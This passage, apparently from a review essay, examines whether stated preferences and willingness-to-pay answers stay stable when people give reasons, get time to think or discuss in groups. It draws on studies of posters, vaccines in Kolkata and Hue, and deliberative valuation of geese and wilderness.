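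A caller reached 40 of the students an average of 25 days after the experiment. The caller asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they meant to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. Students who had given reasons averaged about half a standard deviation lower on these questions than the others. On the day of the experiment, they had rated their chosen poster at least as highly as the other students rated theirs, so the difference must have arisen later.

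Wilson and colleagues suggest that people judge art by qualities they can't easily describe. Someone who likes a Monet painting of a haystack may, when asked to explain their opinion, find it easiest to say that a haystack is a dull subject. Students gave about two reasons for liking each humorous poster and one for disliking it, and their ratings closely followed the reasons they had written. Once the poster was on the wall, they presumably stopped analysing it and went back to their usual taste. Giving reasons affected satisfaction mainly among students who had taken few art courses, perhaps because the others could put their real reasons into words. However, the sample was too small to establish this difference.

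This account and the one about varying weights make different predictions. If giving reasons always drew attention to the same easily described features, people who gave reasons twice would reach the same unusual verdict both times, and their answers would change only when they stopped giving reasons. If different reasons came to mind each time, even two carefully reasoned answers would disagree. The poster experiment supports the first account and the face experiments support the second. Both could be true, but the first implies that a researcher could find good test–retest reliability for a preference that people don't act on at home.

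Most students in the jam study had to write about the jams from memory because they tasted all five first, a weakness noted in The MIT Press Reader. Five students in an early version wrote about each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'. The poster study avoided the reliance on memory because the posters stayed in view while students wrote. Students may also have wanted their ratings to match their stated reasons, but in the poster study the experimenter threw the written reasons away before the ratings, and the students chose in private.

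### Feelings and transitivity

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) measured internal consistency instead of repeatability. Participants saw eight or ten electronic gadgets, such as a pen with a built-in radio, and chose between every possible pair. The researchers then counted cycles, which are violations of transitivity in which someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. With eight gadgets, someone who chose at random from each pair would produce about 14 cycles.

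The experiments varied how far people relied on emotion. Among 534 online participants, those who chose between pictures of ten gadgets averaged 2.7 cycles, and those who chose between names averaged 4.6. To test whether pictures had just helped people remember their earlier choices, the researchers ran a version with 75 students in which some saw both pictures and names. These students averaged 1.2 cycles, close to the 1.4 for names alone and well above the 0.4 for pictures alone, although they had at least as much to help them remember as those who saw only pictures. In another experiment with 88 students, those who saw the gadgets in colour averaged 1.1 cycles, and those who saw them in black and white averaged 2.2.

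The experiment that comes closest to testing thought itself had only 40 participants. Half of them had to remember a ten-digit code while choosing, which left less capacity for reasoning, and the other half had a three-digit code. People with the ten-digit code averaged 0.7 cycles, while those with the three-digit code averaged 1.9. The people with the longer code may have coped by using a simpler rule. Someone who ranks gadgets by one feature alone, such as how useful they look, will never produce a cycle, but may be ignoring much of what they care about. Lee and colleagues reply that the average ranking of the gadgets did not differ significantly between conditions, but with so few people, that does not rule out a simpler rule.

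None of these experiments asked anyone to think longer or give reasons, and people with the long and short codes took equally long to choose. The experiments show that people's choices can be more coherent when they rely on their feelings, at least with gadgets, but not whether they would make the same choices a month later.

### Unconscious thought

Dijksterhuis is better known for a related, bolder claim, that people make better complex decisions if they are distracted for a few minutes and think about the choice unconsciously. In a typical experiment, participants read a long series of facts about four imaginary cars. Some then think about the cars while others solve puzzles, and everyone tries to pick the best car, defined as the one with the most good features. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of distracted participants chose correctly, against 31% of those who thought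 about the cars.

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested the claim with 399 psychology students, under conditions that the theory's supporters had identified as most favourable. Each student made one choice after thinking and another after three minutes of word puzzles. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% of the time after the puzzles, a difference that was not significant. Using only each student's first choice, the researchers calculated that the results were nearly eight times as likely if distraction had no advantage as if it had the advantage found in the six earlier experiments. Their review of the published research found significant advantages only in studies with small samples. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, had already reported several failures to reproduce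 the effect.

This result does not directly refute the claim about consistency. The students chose only once from each set of options, so the experiment could not show whether they would repeat their choices. It tested accuracy, by whether they picked the car with the most good features. But the result removes some of the theory behind the consistency experiments. Because those experiments also had small samples, it is now more important that other researchers repeat them with larger ones. The result does not support the opposite view either, since thinking about the options did not improve the students' choices.

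### When giving reasons helps

Leisti and Häkkinen (2017), in *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, found a case in which giving reasons made preferences more stable. Participants chose between versions of the same photograph that differed slightly in blur, noise, colour or brightness. They explained their choices in some conditions and chose silently in others, and the researchers measured stability by counting intransitive choices. Explaining did not help while the task was completely new, but it helped participants learn, and their preferences became more stable over time as they settled on how much each kind of flaw mattered.

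The differences between these photographs were faint but easy to name, and looking for reasons may have led participants to notice flaws they would have missed. People can't easily name everything that makes a face or a painting attractive. Leisti and Häkkinen draw on other psychologists' proposal that the effect of giving reasons depends on two kinds of knowledge. People who have a practised feel for something but few words for it are easily misled by their own explanations, while people who know the relevant concepts but have little experience benefit from reasoning. Explaining should make little difference to experts, who have both kinds of knowledge, or to complete novices, who have neither.

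The harmful effect is therefore most credible when people judge by look or taste, can't easily explain their opinions, and spend seconds or minutes finding reasons. It is less likely for choices that depend on a few plain facts. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, because people can probably state their real reasons for liking one.

A public good or a state of illness falls between these cases. Like the complicated apartments, it has many features to weigh, but the students saw each fact about an apartment for only two seconds and then had to rate the apartments from memory. A survey can let respondents consult a written description for as long as they need. Many respondents will also have no settled taste in wetlands that a hasty explanation could disturb, so the results for posters and jellybeans are a poor guide to how more time would affect their answers.

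## Survey experiments that give respondents time to think

Economists have directly tested whether extra time changes what people say they would pay. To interpret the results, we need to know how consistent such answers are without extra time. In *Test-retest reliability of willingness to pay* (2006), Alan Shiell and Penelope Hawe interviewed a random sample of the public three times over five weeks about the same hypothetical intervention. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation and judged it acceptable but not substantial. The average answer shifted between the first and second interviews, and some people changed their answers differently from the rest. The results were sensitive to very high values from four participants.

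The coastal choice experiment mentioned earlier, *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, gave a less encouraging result. It asked 387 visitors to a New Zealand peninsula to rank the same six plans for a beach in October 2013, January 2014 and April 2014. The plans combined a sea wall, restored dunes or no protection with a bare or built-up headland, and each had a price in yearly taxes. People gave a plan the same rank 29% of the time between the first and second surveys and 28% between the second and third, compared with 17% for random ranking, so practice did not make their rankings more consistent. Average willingness to pay (WTP) for restored dunes went from $88 to $32 and then $61, with wide margins of error. But in all three surveys, people on average valued dunes above sea walls and opposed houses on the headland.

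Ranking six plans is a demanding test of whether preferences are stable. In health and food surveys that ask people to pick one option, about 60% to 80% of choices are the same when researchers repeat the question within weeks or months.

Brouwer came closest to retesting people who had not been hurried. He asked Dutch households by post about paying for marine reserves in the North Sea, so that they could think it over at home, and telephoned some of them two weeks later to ask again. Average willingness to pay fell by 12.7% among the 89 people asked one yes-or-no question about a price. Among the roughly 180 people asked two, it fell by 3.2% when estimated from the first answer alone and by 1.6% when estimated from both. None of these falls was statistically significant. Memory may have helped keep the answers stable, since 45% of the people asked two questions correctly recalled the maximum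 they had named after those questions. The survey had no group that answered in a hurry, so it cannot show whether the extra time made any difference.

### How the protocol works

In a typical face-to-face survey, an interviewer describes a good and asks for a decision within minutes. Under the time-to-think protocol, the interviewer describes the choice at one visit and records the answer at a later one. In *Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"*, Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011) report using this protocol in Kolkata in 2004 to study demand for improved cholera and typhoid vaccines that were not yet on sale. They interviewed 559 parents, about half of them in a single session.

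At the first visit, an interviewer asked about the family's experience of vaccines, described one of two new vaccines, and gave reasons for and against buying it. Respondents also received a card listing four things to consider: their income, their risk of catching the disease, the other treatments available, and how well the vaccine worked.

People in the single-session group then heard one of four prices between 10 and 500 rupees (about $0.22 to $11), chosen at random. They said whether they would buy the vaccine for themselves at that price, how certain they were, and how many they would buy for their household. Those willing to pay something then marked each of 15 prices green if they were sure they would pay it, red if they were sure they would not, and yellow otherwise.

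With the other group, the interviewer stopped before naming a price and arranged to come back the next day. Respondents kept the card, and the interviewer encouraged them to think overnight about what the vaccine was worth to them and to discuss it with their household. At the second visit they answered the same questions. The interviewer also asked how long they had thought about it, whom they had talked to and whether they had looked anything up.

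### Results from Nigeria to South Africa

Cook and colleagues review the earlier studies. In Nigeria, Dale Whittington and colleagues (1992) asked about connections to a new water supply and gave half their respondents a night to think. Those respondents were willing to pay, on average, about 37% less for public taps and 32% less for private ones, and the result held under four methods of analysis. In Ghana, Whittington and colleagues (1993) found that time to think had no reliable effect on willingness to pay for better sanitation. Extra time lowered willingness to pay only for sewer connections, and only among people who already had piped water.

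A study of sanitation in the Philippines by Donald Lauria and colleagues (1999) bears more directly on stability. Interviewers named one price and then a higher or lower one, as in the survey by Bateman and colleagues. A higher opening price led to higher WTP among people who answered at once, but not among people who had time to think. Their answers were therefore more stable, in that they depended less on how the question was put, but this is a single result.

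Svedsater (2007), in *Ambivalent statements in contingent valuation studies*, gave some students in London much longer to think. The 111 participants considered a yearly donation to a campaign to save the African elephant and marked on a grid how certain they were that they would pay each of 11 amounts from £2 to £400. One group of 37 took seven to ten days to answer. Their average willingness to pay, weighted by certainty, was £12.83, compared with £17.64 in a group that answered at once.

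Nearly all the difference was in amounts the students doubted they would pay. On average, they would definitely pay £6.46 with time to think and £7.25 without, which is not a significant difference. For amounts they thought they had a one-in-four chance of paying, the averages were £29.66 with time to think and £53.89 without.

Svedsater also measured the range between the amount that half the students would definitely pay and the amount that half would definitely refuse. It ran from £5.40 to £199.50 among students who answered at once and from £3.90 to £102.70 among those who had time to think. The range was about half as wide with time to think, partly because the amounts themselves were smaller. The top was still 26 times the bottom, compared with 37 times among students who answered at once.

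A third group had no delay, but before answering they said whether they agreed with seven statements about the issue, such as that poachers and others responsible should pay. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of students who had not seen the statements. A quick prompt to consider several sides apparently had less effect than a week's delay, although groups of 37 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

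Some researchers use a drop-off survey, in which the interviewer leaves the questionnaire and collects it later. Rodelio Subade (2007) surveyed people in the Philippines about paying to protect a coral reef, randomly assigning them to a drop-off survey or an ordinary interview. Willingness to pay was about 50% lower in the drop-off group. The method requires respondents who can read, and they may skip ahead in the questionnaire. They also answer without the interviewer present, so the difference cannot be attributed to extra time alone.

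People tend to say they would pay more than they really do, so researchers often welcome lower stated amounts. Tilley, Logar and Günther (2016), in *The effect of giving respondents time to think in a choice experiment*, tested whether answers given after a delay were closer to behaviour. They asked households in rural South Africa what payment they would accept for using a toilet that separates urine and carrying the urine to a collection point. Of 803 respondents, 177 had 24 hours to decide and 626 answered at once. The researchers then ran a real programme with the same households. Both groups had asked for far less than their later behaviour implied they wanted, and the group given 24 hours was further off.

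### The vaccine studies in four countries

Cook and colleagues ran similar experiments in Vietnam, Bangladesh and Mozambique. The table gives a range where the estimated fall varied by vaccine, district or method of calculation.

| Place and year | Respondents | How people answered | Fall in average WTP for one's own vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, Vietnam, 2003 | 400 | Six choices between a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine and neither | 60% for typhoid, over 100% for cholera |
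| Kolkata, India, 2004 | 559 | Yes or no to one price, then the traffic-light card | 12% to 41% |
| Matlab, Bangladesh, 2005 | 591 | Yes or no to one price | 35% to 68% |
| Beira, Mozambique, 2005 | 991 | Traffic-light card | About 30% |

The fall of more than 100% occurs because the statistical model for Hue estimated the value of a weak cholera vaccine at slightly below zero. Cook and colleagues report an average reduction of 41%, or 36% excluding that fall. Willingness to pay for vaccinating the whole household fell by an average of 28% in the three places where they measured it.

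Many of the differences, taken one at a time, were not statistically significant. In Kolkata and Matlab, the researchers could compare the share of people who said yes at 20 combinations of price and vaccine or district. The share was lower with time to think in 16 of these, higher in two and the same in two, but only two differences were significant even at the lenient 10% level. This is partly because the groups were small, with about 35 people each in Kolkata and 25 in Matlab. In groups this small, chance alone often produces a gap of more than 10 percentage points.

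Answers to a single yes-or-no question can be noisy. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) covers 120 sets of such data, with an average of 71 people at each price. In 22% of comparisons between prices, a larger share of people agreed to pay the higher price. This also happened in part of Matlab, where 54% of the single-session group would buy at $0.74 but 67% would buy at $1.10. One of the two significant effects of time to think was at that $1.10 price, so it may be partly due to an unusually keen group of respondents.

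The consistent direction is more persuasive than any single comparison. If time made no difference, at least 16 of the 18 unequal pairs would show a fall only about once in 1,500 attempts. The fall was also significant in models that combined the prices and adjusted for respondents' characteristics.

The evidence from Hue is weaker than its large percentages suggest. Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines*, reported that the fall there was highly significant for every vaccine, but the later four-country paper found no significant difference. The group given time to think also had lower incomes and less education, with only 11% having been to university, against 26% of the other group. Since better-educated and wealthier people in Hue generally valued the vaccines more, these differences may explain some of the fall.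 To stop word spreading between neighbours, the researchers finished the single-session interviews before starting the others, so local events in between could also have affected the comparison.

People with time to think were often more certain. In Kolkata, 86% were "very certain" of their answer about the cholera vaccine, compared with 68% in the single-session group, but there was no difference for typhoid. The yellow range of uncertain prices was also narrower in Kolkata and Beira. The fall in demand remained, and usually grew, when Cook and colleagues left out everyone who was uncertain about buying the vaccine. This suggests that time to think does more than reduce the number of unsure people who say yes to be agreeable.

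### Contradictions in the Hue choices

Because each person in Hue made six choices, the researchers could also check internal consistency. They looked for violations of transitivity and monotonicity, and for reversals, such as preferring a vaccine to no vaccine on one card but rejecting the same vaccine on another. They called the absence of reversals "stability", but they measured it within one set of cards, not between answers given weeks apart.

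Cook and colleagues found at least one contradiction in the answers of 22 of the 200 people who responded in a single session (11%) and 14 of the 200 who had a night to think (7%). Only one person violated transitivity. For its significance test, the original report gives rates of 10.5% and 6.5%, which is one person fewer in each group, and a p-value of 0.08. The test was one-tailed, counting only differences in the expected direction, so the evidence that time to think reduced contradictions is weak.

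About half the respondents chose the same type of vaccine on every card or always chose neither, so the researchers could not have detected any contradiction in their choices. Without these respondents, the rates were 21.8% and 13.1% (one-tailed p = 0.05).

The single-session group could also revise their choices overnight, and the number who contradicted themselves fell from 22 to 18. Violations of monotonicity fell from 12 to 8, but reversals fell only from 15 to 14. Reconsidering their choices seems to have helped people notice when they had accepted a worse deal more than it helped them decide which vaccines they wanted.

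The cards may account for some of the improvement. People who kept all six overnight could compare them, pick the best vaccine and reject the rest, which would keep their answers consistent.

### Why people offer less after a night's thought

Cook and colleagues suggest seven ways time could change people's answers, and more than one may operate at once. The simplest is that time gives people some distance from the interviewer. Someone may say yes out of politeness to a visitor who has just spent half an hour describing a vaccine. The large fall in the drop-off survey fits this explanation. In the vaccine studies, though, respondents still had to give their decision to an interviewer the next day, so they escaped the pressure only while deciding.

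A long description also focuses respondents on one product and draws their attention away from other expenses. They may think of expenses such as rent only after the interviewer has left. The single-session group heard a reminder about their budget too, so if this explanation is right, a spoken reminder doesn't have the same effect as time to think. In Hue, people who had a night to think responded more strongly to price. This would be expected if they were considering other uses for the money, but less random error in their answers could produce the same pattern.

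Time also lets people consult their families, so their answers may reflect the household's preference rather than their own. Across the four sites, 69% of those given time discussed the decision with someone at home. This does not seem to explain the fall, because people who had discussed the decision tended, if anything, to want more vaccines, and the effect of time remained when the researchers excluded these people. But people chose whether to discuss it, so these comparisons are less reliable than those between the two halves of the sample.

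Respondents may also answer strategically. Someone who wants a vaccine to reach the market may say yes to encourage its makers, without meaning to buy it. Having a night to think of this strategy should raise stated demand, but demand fell. Neighbours could also compare the prices they had heard and agree on an answer, but Whittington and colleagues found no sign of this in informal group interviews in Nigeria. New information is an unlikely cause too, since only 6% of respondents in Kolkata and 2% in Hue consulted any other source.

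Another possibility is that people have limited attention during an interview and ignore features of the options that they would weigh with more time. This could matter in Hue, where each card compared two vaccines on effectiveness, duration and price. The explanation is less convincing for a yes-or-no question about one vaccine, where WTP also fell.

The remaining explanation is that people discover what they want, as Plott supposed. It fits the greater certainty, the somewhat less frequent contradictions and the disappearance of starting-point bias in the Philippines. But if thinking caused the differences, we might expect those who thought longest to differ most from the single-session group. Among respondents given time to think, the median spent about 20 minutes on the decision, and Cook and colleagues found no significant link between minutes spent and demand. As in the kidney study,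 people who found the decision hard may have taken longer, which could hide a real effect. Or the break may have mattered more than the thinking.

### Whether the later answers last

If time to think helps people discover their preferences, they should also repeat their considered answers more reliably than others repeat hurried ones. Cook and colleagues review both retest studies and time-to-think studies, but describe none that compared retest results for respondents given time to think with those for respondents who answered at once. Their own experiments did not make this comparison either. The overnight revisions in Nigeria and Hue provide two answers from the same person, but only the second followed a night's thought.

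The gain in certainty may make preferences more stable. In the coastal survey, 180 people said at the outset that they would probably or definitely make the same choice in real life, and their valuations were more stable over the next six months than those of the whole sample. But these people may have had settled views before the survey began, unlike someone who becomes surer overnight.

Researchers running a retest would also need to measure the gap between each person's two answers as a share of the amount offered. If people offer 40% less and their answers vary in proportion, the gap will also shrink by 40%, even though nobody has become more consistent.

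Cook and colleagues think cost deters most researchers from arranging even a second visit. The coastal survey questioned people online instead, but only 387 of the original 1,059 respondents completed all three rounds.

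## Group discussion before stating a willingness to pay

Most people who took the vaccine question home talked it over with their families, but the researchers did not organise or observe those conversations. In deliberative monetary valuation, people discuss a good in a group as part of the survey and then state a money value for it, alone or jointly. Bunse, Rendon and Luque (2015), in *What can deliberative approaches bring to the monetary valuation of ecosystem services?*, reviewed 29 papers on the method and found that researchers mostly modelled the discussion on citizens' juries, in which a dozen or more people hear witnesses over several days and recommend a course of action.

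In *Beyond rationality towards reasonableness*, Bartkowski distinguishes two versions of this method. In one, the group agrees on a single willingness to pay (WTP). In the other, each member states an individual WTP after the discussion, and the researchers combine these amounts as they would in an ordinary survey. Only the second version can show whether each person's answer is stable.

The best-known form of the second version is the market stall. MacMillan, Philip and colleagues (2002), in *Valuing the non-market benefits of wild goose conservation*, used it to find out what the Scottish public would pay to protect geese that damage farmers' crops. Five to ten people meet for an hour. A moderator gives them a folder of information, explains how households would pay, answers questions and lets them discuss the project. Each person then writes down a bid in private. Over the next week, participants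 keep a diary of their thoughts and can read about the subject or talk to their families. They then meet for another hour to discuss anything unresolved, and bid again.

Participants in the goose study bid by filling in a card listing eight possible yearly tax increases, from 75p to £220, that a household would pay for ten years. They marked whether they would definitely pay, probably pay, probably not pay or definitely not pay each amount, or were not sure. They then sealed the card in an envelope.

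### How discussion changes the amount

MacMillan and colleagues recruited 52 people for eight groups and compared them with 51 people who answered the same card in an interview at home. Group members said they would definitely pay an average of £3.67 a year at the first meeting and £4.49 at the second, compared with £15.29 for interviewees. Including amounts people would probably pay raised the averages to £12.83 and £8.79 in the groups and £23.02 in the interviews. The interview averages were roughly two to four times as high as the group averages, although a few large bids could account for much of the difference. One interviewee who would definitely pay £220 adds more than £4 to the average of 51 people.

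The researchers note that people in surveys typically offer between two and ten times what they really pay, so the lower bids may be more accurate. The researchers had no real payments to check this against. In the South African toilet study, people who had time to think gave answers that were further from their later behaviour.

In Iceland, by contrast, discussion raised the amounts people stated. Lienhoop and MacMillan (2007), in *Contingent Valuation*, asked people about a plan to build three hydroelectric schemes in a wilderness area. People who wanted the schemes stated the most they would pay for benefits such as new roads and recreation on the reservoirs. People who preferred the wilderness stated the least they would accept for its loss. Average willingness to pay was more than three times as high in the discussion groups as in interviews. The median amount people would accept was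 about twice as high, at 50,000 krona (about €570) in the groups and 25,500 in interviews.

Vargas and Diaz (2017), in *Going along with the crowd?*, also found higher bids after discussion. They asked fishermen on the Meta River in Colombia about a charge on their electricity bills to restore habitats that a navigation project would damage. Fishermen who discussed the plan offered nearly twice as much as those who answered alone.

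| Study | People in groups | People alone | Average WTP in groups | Average WTP alone | Differences other than discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacMillan and colleagues, Scotland | 50 at the second bid | 51 | £4.49 a year | £15.29 a year | More time and information; written instead of spoken answers |
| Lienhoop and MacMillan, Iceland | 53 | 62 | €243 | €73 | Recruitment, setting and payment for attending |
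| Vargas and Diaz, Colombia | 55 | 99 | $6.09 a month | $3.23 a month | Recruitment; a facilitator to answer questions |

The Icelandic averages come from only 31 people, because most participants asked for compensation or named no amount. Vargas and Diaz also cite several studies in which discussion made no significant difference, and some in which people offered more for certain features of a project and less for others.

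Lienhoop and MacMillan suggest that the Icelandic schemes were more complex and less familiar than geese, so people who knew little about them bid cautiously in interviews. They gave this explanation after seeing the results, and it only partly fits the Colombian case. The fishermen there knew their river well and still offered more after discussion, though they may have known little about the proposed compensation plan.

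MacMillan, Hanley and Lienhoop (2006) tested the effect of familiarity more directly in *Contingent Valuation*. They asked people to value an unfamiliar good, the reintroduction of a bird of prey called the red kite, and a familiar one, electricity from wind power. Participants gave several valuations as they received information, time to think and a chance to discuss the good. Average willingness to pay for the red kite project changed significantly between the first and last valuations, but the average for wind power did not. The researchers concluded that a single survey question may be adequate for familiar goods but not for unfamiliar ones.

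This fits Fischhoff's expectation that people have settled preferences about familiar things. But the average for wind power may have stayed steady because individual changes cancelled out. Kites and wind power also differ in ways other than familiarity, so a study with only one familiar and one unfamiliar good cannot rule out other explanations.

### How far bids move after a discussion

The goose study is one of the few to measure how individuals' bids change after a group discussion. Between the two meetings, 37% of participants changed the most they would definitely pay (20% raised it and 17% lowered it). The correlation between the two sets of bids was 0.59, in the middle of the range that Jorgensen gives for sound retests of ordinary surveys, so there is no sign that the first discussion had made bids unusually repeatable.

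The published averages and margins of error imply that bids had a standard deviation of about £6 at the first meeting and £8.60 at the second. With a correlation of 0.59 between the two, the change in a person's bid has a standard deviation of about £7, which is more than the average bid. Most people did not change their bids, so a minority must have changed theirs by large amounts. Some smaller changes may have gone unrecorded because the card offered nothing between £12 and £22, or between £33 and £108.

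These figures are hard to interpret as a test of stability because the week between the meetings was part of the method. Participants were supposed to reconsider, and many did. Some went to the library or visited a bird reserve, and several talked to their children, who tended to care more about geese than their parents did. One man lowered his bid after watching a television programme about tigers in India and deciding that he cared more about tigers. A changed bid could therefore reflect careful thought or random error. The researchers did not collect a third bid after the second meeting, which would have tested whether the considered answers were stable. They also did not collect a second bid from the interviewees for comparison.

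Philip and MacMillan (2005), in *Exploring Values, Context and Perceptions in Contingent Valuation Studies*, came somewhat closer to an ordinary retest. In Aberdeen, 71 volunteers discussed several wildlife projects in groups and filled in a payment card for each. A week later, the moderator telephoned them and asked the same questions, without a second discussion. About a third of participants had changed their minds about supporting at least one project.

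How often they did so depended on the project. At the meeting, 86% had supported a plan to increase the number of capercaillie, a rare grouse, and few people changed their view of it. Views were much less settled on a plan to move hedgehogs from the Western Isles to the mainland to stop them eating the eggs of rare birds. Over the week, the share who were unsure about this plan fell from 47% to 19%, and opposition rose from 34% to 56%.

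Many people also revised their bids, about as many upwards as downwards. None of the changes in average willingness to pay was statistically significant, not even the 27% rise for a mink cull. Philip and MacMillan considered the later answers more valid, partly because fewer people were unsure about every project. However, people wrote their first answers on a card and gave their second aloud to the moderator. One interviewee in the goose study admitted avoiding the "not sure" option for fear of prolonging the interview, and people on the telephone may have done the same. Philip and MacMillan suggested trying a longer interval in future studies and collecting the second answer privately on paper.

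Vargas and Diaz also let their 55 group members revise their bids after a final round of discussion at the same meeting, and only four did. That looks much more stable than the Scottish results, but participants could easily remember what they had just written and had no time to consult their families or reconsider their budgets.

Research on the method continues. Chen et al. (2025), for example, studied deliberation in an online survey about a nature reserve on Fanjing Mountain in south-western China. But there is still very little data on whether people repeat the bids they make after a discussion, and the two Scottish studies cover only a week.

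### Certainty, attention and protest answers

Supporters of deliberative valuation usually cite other evidence that it improves people's answers. How certain people say they are does not clearly favour it. In the goose study, interviewees, who had thought about the question for only a few minutes, answered "definitely" (yes or no) to 75% of the amounts on the card. Group members did so for 55% at the first meeting and 64% at the second, a week later.

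MacMillan and colleagues suggest that interviewees may have been reluctant to admit doubt to a stranger, or that discussion may have made group members more aware of reasons for doubt. In either case, certainty would be a poor measure of how well someone has thought about a question. Someone who learns that geese are expensive to protect but also attract visitors may understand the choice better but find it harder to make.

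The evidence on attention is more favourable. During the Icelandic sessions, Lienhoop and MacMillan recorded signs of "disengagement", such as boredom, interruptions by mobile phones, and feeling rushed. They classed 5.7% of group members and 46.8% of interviewees as disengaged. Protest answers, which do not express a genuine valuation, were also rarer in the groups (3.8% against 16.1%). An example is an offer of nothing from someone who values the wilderness but objects to the form of payment. Group members were less likely to leave the willingness-to-pay question unanswered (23% against 37%), but this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

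Fewer protests and non-answers make a survey more useful because researchers can include more people's preferences. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of discussion. Group members had agreed in advance to come to a university and received €20 to €25 for doing so, while the researchers approached interviewees in parks and at an airport. Lienhoop and MacMillan ran the sessions themselves and relied partly on their own judgement to decide who was disengaged. They also counted time pressure as disengagement, even when the interview caused it. A paid interview by appointment might have produced much the same improvement.

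Another test is how well income and attitudes predict people's bids. Random error is unpredictable, so better predictions suggest that the bids contain less of it. In Iceland, a statistical model explained 53% of the variation in the compensation that group members demanded, but only 3% among interviewees. In the goose study, the figures were 37% after the second meeting and 17% in interviews.

These percentages are adjusted for the number of factors in the model, but they come from small samples. The Icelandic models used only 22 group members and 24 interviewees, and the researchers found no satisfactory model for willingness to pay. In the published goose results, interviewees who gave wildlife a lower priority offered more for geese, although the paper describes its results as agreeing with expectations. This may be a misprint, but it makes the comparison with the group model harder to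 trust. The comparison also could not show whether people repeat their bids later, even if it were sound.

### Separating time, information and talk

The market stall differs from an ordinary interview in several ways, any of which could explain a difference in results. In the goose study, group members had more time and information, talked to one another and to a moderator, and answered in private. MacMillan and colleagues proposed comparing group members with people who have the same time and information but no group discussion. They also proposed testing the effect of the secret ballot separately, since people may offer less when no interviewer is listening.

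The Icelandic study was meant to keep time and information the same so that only discussion differed. Both samples received the same folder, but group members read it carefully, while many interviewees only leafed through it. As a result, 37% of interviewees felt they had too much information, compared with none of the group members. About 30% of group members wanted more, compared with about 10% of interviewees. The moderator and other members also supplied further facts during the discussion. Giving both samples the same folder therefore did not ensure that they learned the same things.

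In their study of red kites, MacMillan, Hanley and Lienhoop found that information, time to think and discussion all influenced how people valued the project, so it would be unwise to credit the whole effect of a market stall to discussion. If a good leaflet and a night to think produce most of the benefit, researchers could get it much more cheaply without bringing people together.

The Colombian researchers also did not randomly assign fishermen to join a discussion or answer alone. They only randomized which of the six discussions each group member joined. The local fishermen's association invited the group members, while the researchers found the others through referrals from one fisherman to the next. Fishermen who attend a meeting of their association may be more willing to pay for a shared cause even before any discussion. Vargas and Diaz adjusted for age, education, income and environmental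 attitudes, but could not rule out such differences.

### Whether members bid alike

Discussion might also make bids look orderly because participants imitate one another. Vargas and Diaz tested this by comparing their six groups with 18 artificial groups, drawn at random from the fishermen who had answered alone. If members had conformed to their own group, bids would vary less within the real groups than within the artificial ones. The average variance was 8.35 in the real groups and 9.72 in the artificial ones, but the difference was not significant. The spread of the groups' averages did not differ significantly either.

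Vargas and Diaz concluded that social pressure had not caused the higher bids. Their procedure may have limited this pressure, because members bid anonymously and did not have to agree, although the room did not prevent them from talking while they filled in their answers.

But the variance within groups was measured in dollars, and the real groups offered nearly twice as much on average. Larger offers usually differ by more dollars. As a share of the average bid, the typical spread was about 47% in the real groups and 97% in the artificial ones, so the bids may have converged. If so, members may have imitated one another or reached similar conclusions from the same facts. With only six groups, the study could not reliably detect a moderate effect.

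Influence within groups also affects how much the other studies can prove. If members' bids resemble one another, each extra member adds less new information than a separate interview would. Statisticians can estimate how many independent people a sample is worth:

effective sample size = number of people ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in bids that lies between groups. The goose study had 52 people in groups of about 6.5. If ρ were 0.2, they would provide only about as much information as 25 independent people. In Tufano's vinegar experiment, ρ reached 0.57 by the last round. At that value, the 52 people would provide only about as much information as 13 independent people. But Tufano's participants saw a market price after each round. Members of a market stall probably influence each other less, because they bid in secret.

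MacMillan and colleagues found no significant difference in bids between their groups, but with eight small groups they could have detected only a large one. A retest has the same problem, because one persuasive member can lead a whole group to reconsider. Several people then change their bids for the same reason, and a researcher who treats them as independent will be too confident about how stable bids are in general. Adding groups helps more than adding people to each group.

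### What design guidance requires

Some critics doubt that better discussion would be enough. *Deliberative monetary valuation (DMV) and democratic valuation (DV)* recommends majority voting instead, arguing that the method addresses only one of six major problems with stated preference surveys, the lack of group discussion. Bunse and colleagues argue that researchers lack a theory of what the resulting amounts mean. A stable bid is of limited use in a cost–benefit analysis if nobody knows whether it represents a personal benefit, a fair contribution or something else.

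*Guidance for Deliberative Monetary Valuation Studies* (Schaafsma, Bartkowski and Lienhoop, 2018) proposes minimum requirements for designing and reporting such studies. It covers how to run the discussion, ask for values, analyse both and assess validity, and it summarises what researchers should report about reliability. The evidence from Scotland suggests that they should report each person's bids on every occasion, the group that person was in, and any discussion or new information between bids.

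Wanek, Bartkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberately vague or vaguely deliberative*, reviewed the studies that had used this method and found no agreed standards for designing them. Some researchers want to help people form informed and stable preferences of their own, while others want to bring out values that go beyond self-interest. Wanek and colleagues expected these aims to lead to different designs, but found that designs varied greatly among studies with the same aim.

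## Whether people answer as citizens or as consumers

Helping people work out what they want for themselves as consumers is a different task from finding out what they think, as citizens, their community ought to do. A person's wants and judgments may conflict, and the philosopher Mark Sagoff made the distinction between them central to the debate about environmental valuation.

In *The Allocation and Distribution of Resources* (2007), Sagoff describes asking his students about Mineral King, a near-wilderness valley in the middle of Sequoia National Park. The US Forest Service had decided to lease it to Disney for a ski resort designed for 14,000 visitors a day. Only about six students had been there or expected to go while it remained undeveloped. Others complained of mosquitoes and the lack of movies. As consumers, most had little use for the wilderness, but someone who would hate to camp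 there, or who would enjoy the skiing, can still think it wrong for the government to allow the resort. Sagoff had already argued in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* that not all political questions are economic.

Group discussion tends to bring out the citizen's view because people have to give each other reasons, and "I would never go there" is a poor reason to give strangers. Some people may change their minds, while others may just not mention their private interests. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994) criticises the idea that people have two roles, and argues that the conflict is between two values they share, protecting nature and pursuing consumption.

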